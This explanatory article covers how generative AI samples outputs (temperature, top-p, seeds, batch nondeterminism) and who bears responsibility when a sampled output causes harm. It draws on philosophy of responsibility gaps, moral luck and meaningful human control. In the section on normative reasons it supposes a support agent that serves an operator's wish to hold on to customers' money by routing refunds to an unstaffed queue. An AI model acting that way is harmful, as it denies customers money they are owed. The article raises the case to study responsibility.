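# Control and Responsibility for Stochastic AI Outputs

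## How a sampled output comes about and who has a hand in it

Generative AI systems such as chatbots, coding assistants and image generators usually choose their outputs at random. For each request, the system assigns a probability, at least implicitly, to every output it could give (the output distribution), and a piece of code called the sampler picks one (a draw). The same request can therefore produce different results. When a result causes harm, people will ask whether anyone could have prevented it, whether anyone can reproduce or explain it, and who is responsible for it.

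Three parties usually contribute to an output. The developer trains the model and decides what to release with it. The operator (the "deployer" in the EU's AI Act) builds the model into a product or workflow and runs it. The user sends the request. One company can be both developer and operator, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a company's customer-support agent, a language model inside a program that lets it call tools to look up an order, check whether a refund is due, issue a credit, or pass the case to a human. A customer writes in about a disputed refund. On one run, the agent looks up order A173. On another run, with the same message and the same model, it escalates the case and gives "refund dispute" as the reason. The two runs differed because the sampler drew a different token at one point.

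### From scores to a draw

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Before each token, the model computes a score for every entry in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The sampler selects one, the program appends it to the text so far, and the model scores the vocabulary again. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 continuations of twenty tokens, so nobody, including the developer, can read through the possible outputs in advance.

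The scores come from a comparison. The model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers and multiplies it against another list, learned in training, for each candidate token. Hydari and Iqbal work this through with lists of only two numbers and a vocabulary of four tokens, one for each action the agent might take. The text condenses to (1.0, 0.5), the list for "look up the order" is (2.0, 1.0), and the score is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. Escalating the case scores 1.35, asking a clarifying question 1.0, and denying the request −1.0. (A real model would split a tool's name into several tokens, and two runs would part at the first piece that differed.)

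Scores are not yet probabilities. The softmax function converts them, with a setting called temperature, *T*, that controls how strongly the high scores dominate:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token *i*, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. At *T* = 1 the four exponentials are 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368. They add up to 19.125, so the look-up gets 12.182 / 19.125, or 0.637. The same scores at three temperatures give:

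| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask for clarification | Deny request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

The model is the same in all three rows. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 nearly triples the chance of an escalation and increases the chance of a flat denial from about one in a thousand runs to about one in thirteen.

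The sampler lays these probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1. At *T* = 1, the look-up covers the stretch from 0 to 0.637, escalation from 0.637 to 0.839, the clarifying question from 0.839 to 0.981, and denial the rest. A pseudo-random generator then supplies a number between 0 and 1, and the stretch it falls in determines the token. If the number is 0.75, the sampler picks escalation at *T* = 1, the look-up at *T* = 0.5, and the clarifying question at *T* = 2. So neither the draw nor the temperature alone caused the escalation.

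The random number generator is a deterministic program, and its starting number, the seed, fixes its whole sequence. With the same seed, weights, text, settings and numerical conditions, the sampler picks the same token every time, which is why Hydari and Iqbal insist that "stochastic" does not mean "unrepeatable". But an operator who rents a model over the internet can rarely keep all of those conditions fixed.

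A sampler can also skip the random draw and take the highest-scoring token at every step, which in this example is always the look-up. This is called greedy decoding, and most software treats a temperature of zero as greedy decoding or something close to it, because the formula would otherwise divide by zero. Greedy text tends to become repetitive. Greedy decoding is also not inherently safer, because a model that scores the wrong action highest will choose it on every run.

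Two further settings limit which tokens can be drawn. Top-k keeps only the *k* most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, credits top-k to Fan and colleagues in 2018 and top-p to Holtzman and colleagues in 2020, and notes that most researchers adjust one setting at a time, usually temperature. In the support example at *T* = 1, a top-p of 0.9 keeps three actions and makes denial impossible at that step. A top-k of 2 also removes the clarifying question. The sampler then rescales the remaining probabilities, which raises the chance of escalation from 20 to 24 percent. An operator who only wanted to exclude unlikely tokens might not expect that increase.

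In image generators, the randomness enters at a different point. A diffusion model, the most common kind, starts from a grid of random numbers (the starting noise) and removes noise in steps until a picture is left. With some samplers, the starting noise is the only source of randomness, so it determines the whole picture. Others add fresh random noise at later steps. Chien and Danks (2025), in *Trustworthiness in Stochastic Systems*, give the example of the prompt "Show me a grilled cheese": the bread, the amount of cheese and the direction of the cut may differ between images, although every image shows the right sandwich. They define stochastic systems very broadly, as any that contain a probabilistic process at any stage, including training, whether or not a user could notice it. For a single disputed output, the randomness at output time matters more, because the randomness of training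 is already fixed in the weights.

### The layers of an agent

The support agent runs in a loop. Its program gathers the conversation, the refund policy, the account history and the list of tools into one text, the context, and sends it to the model. The model and sampler produce an output. The program parses that output into an action, a tool carries out the action and returns a result, and the program stores the result and starts again. Variation can enter at any point.

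Hydari and Iqbal distinguish six layers. The right-hand column below divides them among developer, operator and user, which Hydari and Iqbal do not do. The division applies to the usual commercial arrangement, in which the operator reaches the model through a paid service.

| Layer | What can differ between runs | In the support example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The next token | The sampler draws "escalate" instead of "look up" | Developer: the scores and which settings exist. Operator: the settings the service accepts |
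| Serving | The scores themselves, slightly | A near-tie between two actions tips the other way | Developer or cloud host; the operator if it runs the model on its own machines |
| Context construction | The text the model receives | A search brings up last year's refund policy | Operator; the user through the wording of the message |
| Parsing and orchestration | The action the program reads off the output | The program rejects a malformed call and tries again | Operator |
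| Tools and environment | The result that comes back | The order has shipped since the last run | Operator: which tools and permissions. Outside parties: the data |
| Business consequence | What happens to the customer | A refund today, or a place in a queue | Operator |

The serving row refers mostly to batch effects, where other requests on the same server slightly alter the arithmetic for this one. The bottom row shows where variation ends up, while the other rows show where it starts. Setting a seed helps only with the top row, so it cannot, for example, stop an order from shipping.

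Small differences grow inside the loop. One changed token alters the context for every later token, and the altered output can become a different action. That action brings back a different result, which then influences everything the model generates afterward. In a chat, the damage may be limited to a change of wording, and Chien and Danks point out that a user may not care which words appear as long as the meaning is right. But a data agent might query a database for customers whose status is "active" on one run, and for those whose status is "active" or "pending" on another. These nearly identical queries return different lists of people.

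*Agentic Security* (2026), a study of language-model agents that test computer systems for weaknesses, bounds the probability that two runs make the same decisions. If a run has *L* sampled decisions, and κ is the largest probability that any one of them comes out the same twice, two runs agree on every decision with a probability of at most κ^*L*. The paper concludes that taking a decision away from the sampler, for instance by sorting files with a fixed rule, helps repeatability far more than lowering the temperature. The toy scores partly support this. Two runs agree on that single step 47 percent of the time at *T* = 1 and 76 percent at *T* = 0.5, but they agree on a chain of five such steps only 26 percent of the time at *T* = 0.5, which is less often than on one step at *T* = 1. The advantage of having fewer decisions shrinks as the temperature nears zero and κ nears 1. The bound also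 covers only identical paths, and two runs can take different paths to the same result.

In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) measured how often real agents diverge across repeated runs. He gave four models from 2024 and 2025 just three tools and the same 200 questions, each of which required combining several documents, and ran every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7. Over ten runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced an average of 2.3 different sequences of actions, and Llama 3.1 70B produced 4.2. Llama's runs had diverged by the second step on half of the questions, compared with 4 to 6 percent for Claude and GPT-5. Questions that took more steps also produced more distinct sequences (a rank correlation of 0.51 over all four models). That fits the compounding argument, but hard questions probably lead to both more steps and more divergence, and Mehta does not claim a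 causal link.

He also found that 61 percent of Claude's errors fell on questions where its runs mostly followed the same one or two paths and the majority answer was wrong, compared with 25 percent of Llama's errors. This result matters more for blame, because an operator may attribute a bad output to an unlucky draw when the system makes that error nearly every time.

### What each party actually decides

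The developer has the most influence over the output but knows the least about the case, since it has never seen this customer or this refund policy. Training fixes the scores that any given context will produce. The developer also sets the defaults and decides when a new model version replaces the old one and whether operators can adjust the sampler.

The operator makes most of the remaining decisions. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) lists what an AI system's behaviour depends on besides its source code, including the model version, the instructions, the tool definitions and the retrieval configuration, and stresses that each can change while the code stays the same. In the support example, the operator wrote the instructions, supplied the escalation tool and could have required a look-up before any escalation, a rule that works whatever the sampler draws.

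Operators have less control over the sampler than the settings suggest. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment in which language models sat a graduate economics exam, set the temperature to zero on every call. Microsoft's documentation lists temperature and top-p as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models. Such a request returns an error if sent directly to OpenAI, but it succeeds through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, and the model samples at its internal default. Mehta had the opposite problem with Gemini 3 Pro, which he reached through a cloud service. At a temperature of 0.7, the model repeated the same actions in more than 99 percent of runs until he also set top-p below 1. In both cases, an operator could sincerely report a temperature that had not controlled the sampling.

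The user decides how to word the request and, sometimes, whether to act on the answer. In the support example, the customer controls little else. The customer cannot see the temperature setting, the tools or the other answers the system could have given, and probably does not know that the answer was sampled.

### Kinds of responsibility

Suppose the escalated case sat in an unstaffed queue over a weekend and the customer, who needed the money on Saturday, missed a rent payment. "Who is responsible?" could then mean several questions, which have different answers. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates them using a scheme that goes back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

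Causal responsibility means only having been a cause. Porter and colleagues suggest a standard test, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. The draw of 0.75 meets this test. So does the temperature of 1, since at 0.5 the same draw would have led to a look-up. The developer's training, the escalation tool, the empty queue and quite possibly the customer's choice of words also meet it. Many things can therefore be causally responsible for an output, and listing them does not yet show who, if anyone, did wrong.

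Moral responsibility requires more than causing an outcome. On Porter and colleagues' account, an outcome is attributable to a person or institution that was a cause of it, could in practice have chosen not to be, and could reasonably have foreseen the result. To deserve blame, that person or institution must also have failed in a duty or fallen below an expected standard of care. On their view the AI agent cannot be morally responsible, because an AI system cannot choose not to act as it does. For the people involved, randomness makes the conditions of choice and foresight harder to apply. The operator could choose the temperature but not the particular output sampled. It could not have foreseen this escalation, but a few hundred test runs would have shown that about one in five such messages would end up in the queue. Philosophers disagree about whether control over the odds is enough for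 blame.

Accountability is a relation between two parties. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it as an actor's obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, an auditor or a parliament, that can put questions and pass judgement, with possible consequences for the actor. He wrote about European government, but the definition carries over easily. It excludes mere openness. An operator that publishes its escalation rates has been transparent, and it becomes accountable only when someone with standing can ask why the queue was empty on a Saturday and do something about the answer. The relation also holds where nobody deserves blame: an operator may owe a full account of an escalation that turns out to have been reasonable. (Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" for deserving blame, which is a different thing.)

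Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to bear a penalty. For negligence in common-law countries, the claimant has to establish a duty of care, a breach of it, harm that the breach caused, and that the harm was of a kind the duty was meant to prevent. A party that caused harm may therefore owe nothing if another element is missing. Because causation is one of the elements, Porter and colleagues treat causal responsibility as necessary for liability. This claim needs an exception, which they mention, because an employer can be liable for the wrongs of an employee. *What's my role?* (2024), a related paper on safety-critical systems, states that such vicarious responsibility requires no causal contribution.

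### Three things called tracing

All of these judgements depend on tracing an output back to where it came from, but writers on AI use "tracing" for different operations.

For some, tracing an output means linking it to a person. The philosophical tracing condition requires that a system's behaviour be traceable to at least one human being who properly understands the system. A security principle from the US standards body NIST, quoted by Azarang, is less demanding. It requires only that an action be traceable to the entity on whose behalf it is taken. For example, a company's AI support agent acts on the company's behalf even if nobody there understands it.

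Others mean finding its cause, also known as attribution. They want to know which phrase in the customer's message, which internal feature of the model or which training document raised the score for escalation to 1.35. The answer is a claim about a mechanism, which researchers have to test by experiment.

The third meaning is tracing the output back to a record. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes traceability as the ability to reconstruct which artifacts, configurations and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time. The same sentence also mentions links to "responsible parties", which shifts the meaning from records to people. The records can cover more than the model. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) describes Singh, Cobbe and Norval's proposal for "decision provenance", which follows data across technical and organisational boundaries.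 For the support agent, that would include where the refund policy came from and who last edited it. Azarang adds that even complete records of origin and connection do not establish whether the evidence available at the time justified deploying the system, and that only the check for this justification can result in a "no".

An output can be traceable in one way but not in others. If a log recorded the full context, the temperature of 1, the draw of 0.75 and the resulting escalation, an engineer could rerun the step and get the same token. The engineer would still not know why the model gave escalation a score of 1.35, and might find no one at the company who had known before that weekend that one customer in five would end up in the queue.

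## Philosophical arguments about chance, control and blame

The operator of the support agent could defend itself over the missed rent payment by pointing to the sampler. Nobody at the company picked escalation for this customer, and nobody could have known in advance that the random number would be 0.75. In steps, the defence goes like this:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it and could have foreseen it.
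2. Nobody controls or foresees which token the sampler will draw.
3. So nobody is responsible for the draw, or for the harm that follows from it.

If the defence works, there is a responsibility gap. Most philosophers accept something like premise 1. Premise 2 is true of the single draw, but control over the single draw is probably not what matters for blame. An operator that fixes the seed beforehand has determined every draw, yet still doesn't know the output until it runs the model. It would be odd to blame that operator more than one that lets the software pick the seed.

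### Machines that learn

Matthias (2004) named the problem in *The responsibility gap*, though he was writing about machines that learn while they work. He starts from the ordinary way of dividing responsibility for a machine. The manufacturer specifies how the machine behaves, and an operator who runs it within that specification accepts responsibility, because she can predict what it will do. For example, the owner is responsible if a candle burns down a house in normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Sometimes nobody is responsible and society bears the loss, as when a NASA technician steers a Mars vehicle through a sandstorm with a twenty-minute signal delay and it falls into a hole.

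Matthias thinks learning upsets this division. Suppose an elevator adjusts itself to a building's traffic by trial and error, and one day it leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to his firm. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach an optimum in the long run. But the elevator changed its own parameters after installation, so the manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent this particular wait. The wait was also not a defect in the usual sense, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors, and its designer must permit them in advance without knowing which ones will occur. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control to be justly blamed, and he also thinks society will not give such machines up.

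A deployed language model usually has fixed weights, so the part of his argument about learning on the job mostly doesn't apply to it, but other parts do. Nobody can tell from the weights what the model will do. An operator that sets the temperature to 1 also resembles the elevator's designer, because it has accepted in advance some outputs that it would not have chosen.

In a footnote, Matthias rejects the obvious answer that the designer can predict errors statistically. He writes that the fact that 97 percent of elevators run close to their optimum is no guarantee against an error, and so doesn't help with the question of responsibility. The main reply to the gap argument works only if he is wrong about this.

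### Answering for the odds

According to that reply, people are responsible for deciding to make a random draw, whether or not they control its result. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the example of someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin. She has to accept that others will hold her accountable for the result, and she can't blame the coin. She had no control over how it landed, but she decided to toss it and what each side would mean. Some laws now rule out the equivalent excuse of blaming an AI.

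The toy scores from the support agent show how much an operator decides in this way. At a temperature of 1, the chance that the agent flatly denies a request is 0.019. Nobody can foresee whether the next customer will get a denial, but over 100 such messages the chance of at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.019)^{100} \approx 0.85$$

At a temperature of 1, the operator should expect about 19 denials per 1,000 messages. At 0.5, it should expect about one. An operator that chooses 1 over 0.5 has therefore chosen about 18 extra denials per 1,000 messages, although it did not choose any of them individually.

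Drug companies are in a similar position. Suppose a company sells a drug that it knows will injure one patient in 10,000. Neither the company nor the doctor can tell which patient, but hardly anyone would conclude that the company bears no responsibility. People expect it to have measured the rate, weighed it against the benefit and warned patients. If responsibility required a guarantee against error, as Matthias's footnote implies, no company could be responsible for a known side effect, which seems clearly wrong.

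But the drug case only partly supports critics of the gap. If the company did all that anyone could reasonably ask, the injured patient may have a claim to compensation, but it is hard to name anyone who deserves blame. Matthias discusses a similar case, a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. Its designers made it more prone to false alarms than to missed cancers, because a missed cancer is worse. He doesn't blame the programmer for a false alarm if everyone knew the program's limits beforehand, since society has then accepted the risk for the benefit. He also allows that the elevator's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning. The two sides are therefore closer than they look, though they still disagree about harm from a well-judged and openly disclosed risk.

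Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that whoever delegates work to an AI agent owes others an explanation of what it does, even if she is not at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. They call this strict moral answerability. Their example is the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour, too many for her to approve individually. If the agent turns away a student it should have passed on to her, she owes the student an explanation, even if she set the agent up sensibly. This obligation resembles accountability in Bovens's sense, and it leaves open whether she deserves blame.

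### Equal care, unequal outcomes

Suppose two companies run the same support agent with the same settings and the same empty weekend queue, and each receives the same message on Friday evening. At one company, the random number used to choose the agent's output is 0.60, and the agent looks up the order and pays the refund. At the other, the number is 0.75, the agent does not pay the refund, and the customer misses a rent payment. Should anyone think worse of the second company?

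The best-known example in Thomas Nagel's classic essay *Moral Luck* (1979) is a truck driver who has neglected his brakes and hits a child who runs into the road. People blame him far more than an equally negligent driver who happened to meet no child, even though he had no control over the child's being there. Yet they also believe that nobody should be judged for what is outside their control. Nagel thought both convictions were deeply held, and did not think anyone could explain away the conflict between them.

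One option is to blame the two companies equally for leaving unstaffed a queue that would receive one in five such messages. The missed rent then affects what the unlucky company owes the customer, but not how badly it behaved. This implies that a company whose agent has never hurt anyone may be just as much at fault as one whose agent has, and few people react that way. If the outcome does affect blame, then who deserves blame depends partly on the sampler, and premise 1 of the gap argument is false as stated. Both companies deserve some blame on either view. Equal treatment would mean that nobody is to blame only if both had been careful, for example if each had put a clerk on duty who unexpectedly fell ill.

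Scale reduces this kind of luck. If each company receives 1,000 such messages, it can expect about 200 escalations, give or take 25, so the companies' records will be similar and will reflect their settings. Rare and serious harms don't even out like this. If an output has a one-in-a-million chance per run, about one operator in a hundred will see it within 10,000 runs, though the other ninety-nine may have been no more careful.

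### Unforeseen outputs and many contributors

A side effect listed on a drug's label is a known kind of injury with a measured rate. The toy support agent's failures are just as easy to list and measure because it has only four actions, but a real agent can also write anything to the customer, including an invented refund policy or legal advice. Tests catch a failure only if someone thought to check for it, and even then 300 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about one percent.

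Whether an operator could have foreseen an output depends on how specifically it is described. Nobody could have foreseen that an agent would promise a refund within 47 days under a "loyalty clause" that doesn't exist, but anyone who knows language models could have foreseen that it would sometimes tell a customer something false. Changing the level of detail can make any output look foreseeable or unforeseeable, and the right level is probably the one at which a precaution would have been possible. An operator doesn't need to anticipate the loyalty clause to check promises of money against the actual policy before they are sent. The claim that the operator is responsible for the odds of such outputs is least convincing when no reasonable precaution at any level would have caught the output.

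Blame is also hard to assign when several people each control part of the odds. Suppose one message in five ends in escalation, the escalation queue is unstaffed at weekends (two days in seven), and one customer in fifty needs the money before Monday. If these facts are independent, roughly one message in 900 leaves a customer in trouble. The engineer who set the temperature could have measured the escalation rate but did not know about the weekend gap. The manager who wrote the staffing rota knew about the gap but not about the escalations. Only the customer knew when the rent was due, so each of them could honestly say that their own contribution looked harmless.

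This doesn't show that nobody is responsible. Someone had the job of putting the agent and the queue together, and failing to ask what happens to a case on a Saturday is an ordinary management failure. *Closing the Responsibility Gap* proposes that when no one seems responsible, responsibility should be allocated by people's prior control and the benefit they expected for themselves. That would usually make the operator responsible, since it runs the agent to save on staff. But expected benefit seems a better reason for making someone pay than for blaming them, since a shareholder who never heard of the agent also benefits from it.

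### Tracking and tracing

The arguments so far concern blame after the event, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask what must be true beforehand for a person to be rightly answerable. Their answer is meaningful human control, a concept from debates about autonomous weapons. It does not require a human to approve each action, and merely pressing a button when a light comes on would not satisfy it.

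They build on the account of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that account, people are responsible for an action if they have guidance control over it, which has two parts. First, the process that leads to the action must respond to reasons. In a wide enough range of circumstances, it would lead the person to recognise a strong reason to act otherwise and act on it. An agoraphobic who knows she ought to help someone in danger in the street but can't leave the house fails this test. Second, the process must be the person's own, in the sense that she has taken responsibility for it. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons quite well, but she fails this second test because the process is someone else's.

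Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend both parts to systems made up of people and machines. Responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition, which requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. They borrow the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which people know something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. An image classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background fails this test, even if it scores well, because it would call a husky in the snow a wolf. Ownership becomes the tracing condition, which requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand it and recognizes that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

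An engineer could test whether the support agent tracks the relevant reasons by adding one fact to the message, that the customer needs the money by Saturday, and running both versions many times. If the chance of an immediate look-up stays at 0.637, the agent isn't responding to that reason. If it rises to 0.9, the agent is responding, although one urgent customer in ten still gets something else. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that probabilistic systems can track reasons, but they leave it to judgement how much reliability a given purpose requires, so their tracking condition doesn't determine whether 0.9 is enough.

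An operator can also improve tracking without changing the model. If a clerk reads the queue within the hour, the customer gets the money in time whether the draw produces escalation or look-up. Similarly, a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists can still be under control if planners give it a separate lane.

Tracing is harder to satisfy than it may seem, because the same person must both understand the system and feel responsible for what it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commander's business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same could easily happen with the support agent. Its engineers might know that identical messages can get different treatment but regard customer care as someone else's job, while the head of customer care expects to deal with complaints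 but believes that identical messages always get identical treatment. Nobody would then meet the condition, even though the company's staff collectively have the necessary knowledge.

Randomness does not necessarily rule out tracing, which requires someone to understand the system. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) write in *Meaningful human control* that nobody could properly understand a thermometer that moved its own mercury at random. Taken literally, this would exclude every system that samples. But someone who knows that a thermometer is usually within a degree of the truth understands it well enough to decide whether to wear a coat. For the support agent, the relevant understanding is probably knowledge of the output distribution and of where each branch leads, which the head of customer care could get from testing.

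### Whose reasons?

Veluwenkamp (2022) points out that "reasons" is ambiguous in the tracking condition. A motivating reason is a state of mind that leads someone to act, such as the belief that it will rain when someone takes an umbrella. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, so if it isn't going to rain, there is no normative reason to take the umbrella. He finds that other writers have mostly explained tracking through people's intentions and plans, and argues that the condition must refer to normative reasons because the theories of responsibility it is based on do.

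The difference matters for the support agent. Suppose its operator wants to hold on to customers' money for as long as possible, and the agent serves that purpose by escalating refunds to a queue that no one staffs. The agent follows the operator's intentions perfectly but doesn't respond to the fact that the customer is owed the money. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately accept a similar result. They hold that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has it under meaningful control, and is plainly guilty for that reason. This is a sensible way to decide who is to blame, but some terrible systems would pass if it were used to test whether a system is safe to release.

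Veluwenkamp also argues that the framework is incompatible with the view, held by many consequentialists, that the same facts give everyone the same reasons to bring about the best outcome. If tracking is to help show which person is responsible, reasons must differ from person to person. Kozlovski adds that there has been little discussion of how the reasons weigh against each other. A fast refund and a careful fraud check are both reasonable aims, and the tracking condition alone doesn't rank them.

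### From a gap in responsibility to a gap in control

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) argue in *Artificial agents* that the whole debate is about the wrong question. They define a responsibility gap as a case where blame is fitting for something an artificial agent did, but no human being can be blamed for it. They call this notion incoherent because if blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it, and nobody can have a reason to do the impossible. They conclude that either somebody can be blamed or blame was never fitting.

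They also explain why people believe in responsibility gaps. Some overlook that a harm can be an accident for which nobody is to blame. Others overlook indirect blame. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car, but he can be blamed because he was sober when he started drinking. By the same reasoning, negligent engineers can be to blame for a self-driving car's accident. Still others judge a machine by the blame an adult would deserve for the same act, though a small child, who also can't be blamed, might be a better comparison.

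Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that a control gap remains when an agent's actual control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. The gap exposes others to an unacceptable risk, and those who design, build and regulate the system have a duty to close it. (They include the operator in the sense used here, though Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reserve "operator" for people who take part directly in the system's decisions.) If the support agent's escalations and empty queue together create an unacceptable risk, the company is at fault before anyone misses a rent payment, and it can fix the problem by changing the queue, the model or both. If the system's risks are acceptable, a bad output is an accident.

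This is more useful to an operator than a dispute about whether gaps exist, and it fits sampled outputs well, since risk is a matter of distributions. But it depends heavily on what counts as "acceptable". Veluwenkamp and Hindriks give the example of a sober driver who has an accident because the sun is in her eyes. They reason that because she is blameless, the risk must have been acceptable. But if we infer acceptability from blamelessness, we can't then use it to decide who is blameless. We need an independent standard, such as comparison with a human support desk, and they warn that the acceptable level of risk may be lower for machines than for people.

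The charge of incoherence is also open to doubt. A customer's resentment may be a fitting response to bad treatment even if it has no proper target, so blame may be fitting even when it can't be placed on anyone. Oimann and Tollon write in *Responsibility gaps and technology* that this part of the debate repeats an older one about the significance of "reactive attitudes" such as resentment and gratitude. If they are right, learning more facts about AI won't settle this part of the debate.

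### Denying the gap and welcoming it

Veluwenkamp lists Daniel Tigard among those who deny that technology creates responsibility gaps. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), Tigard treats responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new kinds of agents. The best case for his view starts from the many things people do when they hold someone responsible: they demand explanations, criticise, impose penalties and insist on change. With the support agent, the customer can demand an explanation from the operator, a regulator can impose a penalty, and engineers can correct the agent or switch it off. If most of the practice still works, it is misleading to say that responsibility has vanished just because no one can be blamed for the particular draw. A defender of the gap will answer that the dispute was about precisely that blame.

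John Danaher takes almost the opposite view in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), arguing that some responsibility gaps are welcome. People sometimes face choices in which every option wrongs somebody, and handing such a choice to a machine can spare them the burden of having made it. A hospital with one ventilator and two equally sick patients might reasonably prefer a random draw, partly so that no doctor has to choose who dies. The argument is strongest when the options are balanced and somebody openly decided to delegate. It doesn't apply when one option is clearly right, such as paying a refund that the company owed.

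### Trust when outputs vary

Chien and Danks argue that even if an operator removed the randomness or gave users control of it, that would not settle whether people should trust the system.

Giving every user the same answer to the same question removes variety where it is useful, as in creative work. It can also make that answer look like the only correct one when the model was nearly as likely to give several others. If users instead get a single dial for variability, they can't separate variation in how the system interprets a request from variation in the details of the answer. A user who asks about sandwiches, for example, may welcome different breads but not different ideas of what a sandwich is. A dial for every stage of the process would require a lot of trial and error, and the settings would interact. Dials also move responsibility onto users. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold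 that people's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control a system, and a customer with a temperature slider has some authority over the system but very little ability to control it.

Chien and Danks therefore replace their broad definition of stochasticity with one that depends on the user. A system is stochastic in the sense that matters for trust if, for a fixed input, its outputs vary in ways that affect what the user cares about, or for reasons the user doesn't know. Even a deterministic machine can be stochastic under this definition. A sandwich-making robot that always stops working in hot weather will seem erratic to an owner who doesn't know that heat is the cause. The support agent's variation between look-up and escalation also counts, but its varied greetings don't.

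The paper concludes that trust depends on whether the system's values match the user's, and it proposes modeling both. It acknowledges that people often can't state their values and that values change. It sets no threshold for how often a system may fail someone before trust becomes a mistake, but it does identify which variation an operator should worry about.

### Credit and blame

*Generative AI Entails a Credit–Blame Asymmetry* (Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2023) argues that people who publish or act on generated text earn less credit for good outputs than they would for their own work, but can still be fully to blame for bad ones. This is because credit for an essay normally depends on skill and effort, much of which the model supplies, while blame for a harmful essay can rest on carelessness alone. A user who publishes an essay without checking it has been careless, however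 little of it they wrote.

Random sampling strengthens the case for blaming users for bad outputs more readily than crediting them for good ones. A user who gets a brilliant first draft and accepts it has mostly been lucky. If the draft contains an invented accusation against a real person, the user cannot plead bad luck in the same way, because they could have read it before publishing. The argument for withholding credit is weaker when users do more. Someone who generates twenty drafts, discards nineteen and rewrites the last has used judgement, much as a photographer does in choosing one frame from a roll, and deserves some credit. They have also had twenty chances to notice the system's mistakes, so an error they let through is harder to excuse.

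## Experiments on producing the same output again

An engineer investigating the missed rent payment will probably start by trying to make the agent escalate the case again, to study the failure directly. If that doesn't work, the company has only the records of the original run. A sampled output can always be repeated in principle, but experiments since 2025 show why hosted services seldom meet the conditions for repeating one, and what they would have to give up to meet them.

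### The proof that sampling repeats

Hydari and Iqbal prove by induction that two copies of a model produce the same text if they have the same weights, the same rule for splitting text into tokens, the same sampler and settings, the same starting text, and random number generators in the same state. The proof also assumes that equal texts lead to scores that are equal to the last digit.

Suppose that before token *n* both copies have the same text so far, $c_n$, and the same generator state, $R_n$. Then:

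1. Equal texts give equal scores, and so equal probabilities.
2. Equal generator states give the same random number, and both generators move to the same next state, $R_{n+1}$.
3. The same sampler, with the same probabilities and the same random number, picks the same token.
4. Both copies append that token, so $c_{n+1}$ is also the same.

The copies match at the first token by assumption, so they match at every later one. Hydari and Iqbal provide code to demonstrate this using two separately loaded copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on an ordinary processor. Both copies sample from the 50 most probable tokens, and with the same seed they should produce the same text.

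### Why hosted services break the proof

On a commercial server, step 1 usually fails. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 and 4 first and then adds the 8 to 1,230, it gets 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. If it starts from 1,230 and adds one 4 at a time, each sum rounds back to 1,230. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) gives an example in which eight numbers add up to 102 different totals, depending on their order.

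A language model computes every score through a long series of such sums. Small programs called kernels do the adding on a graphics processor (GPU), which has many cores working in parallel. When the server processes many requests together in a batch, there is enough work for all the cores, and each core can complete a whole sum by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum into pieces, spreads them over several cores and adds up the partial results, which changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. A kernel is batch-invariant if it adds in the same order whatever the size of the batch. Most kernels are not, because the fastest order depends on the batch.

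The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, which users can neither see nor control. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, points out that the server is deterministic in a strict sense, since the same set of requests always gives the same results. But each user supplies only one of those requests, so the result they get depends on other people's requests. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a further dependence in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their sub-networks, because other requests in the batch can affect which ones are used.

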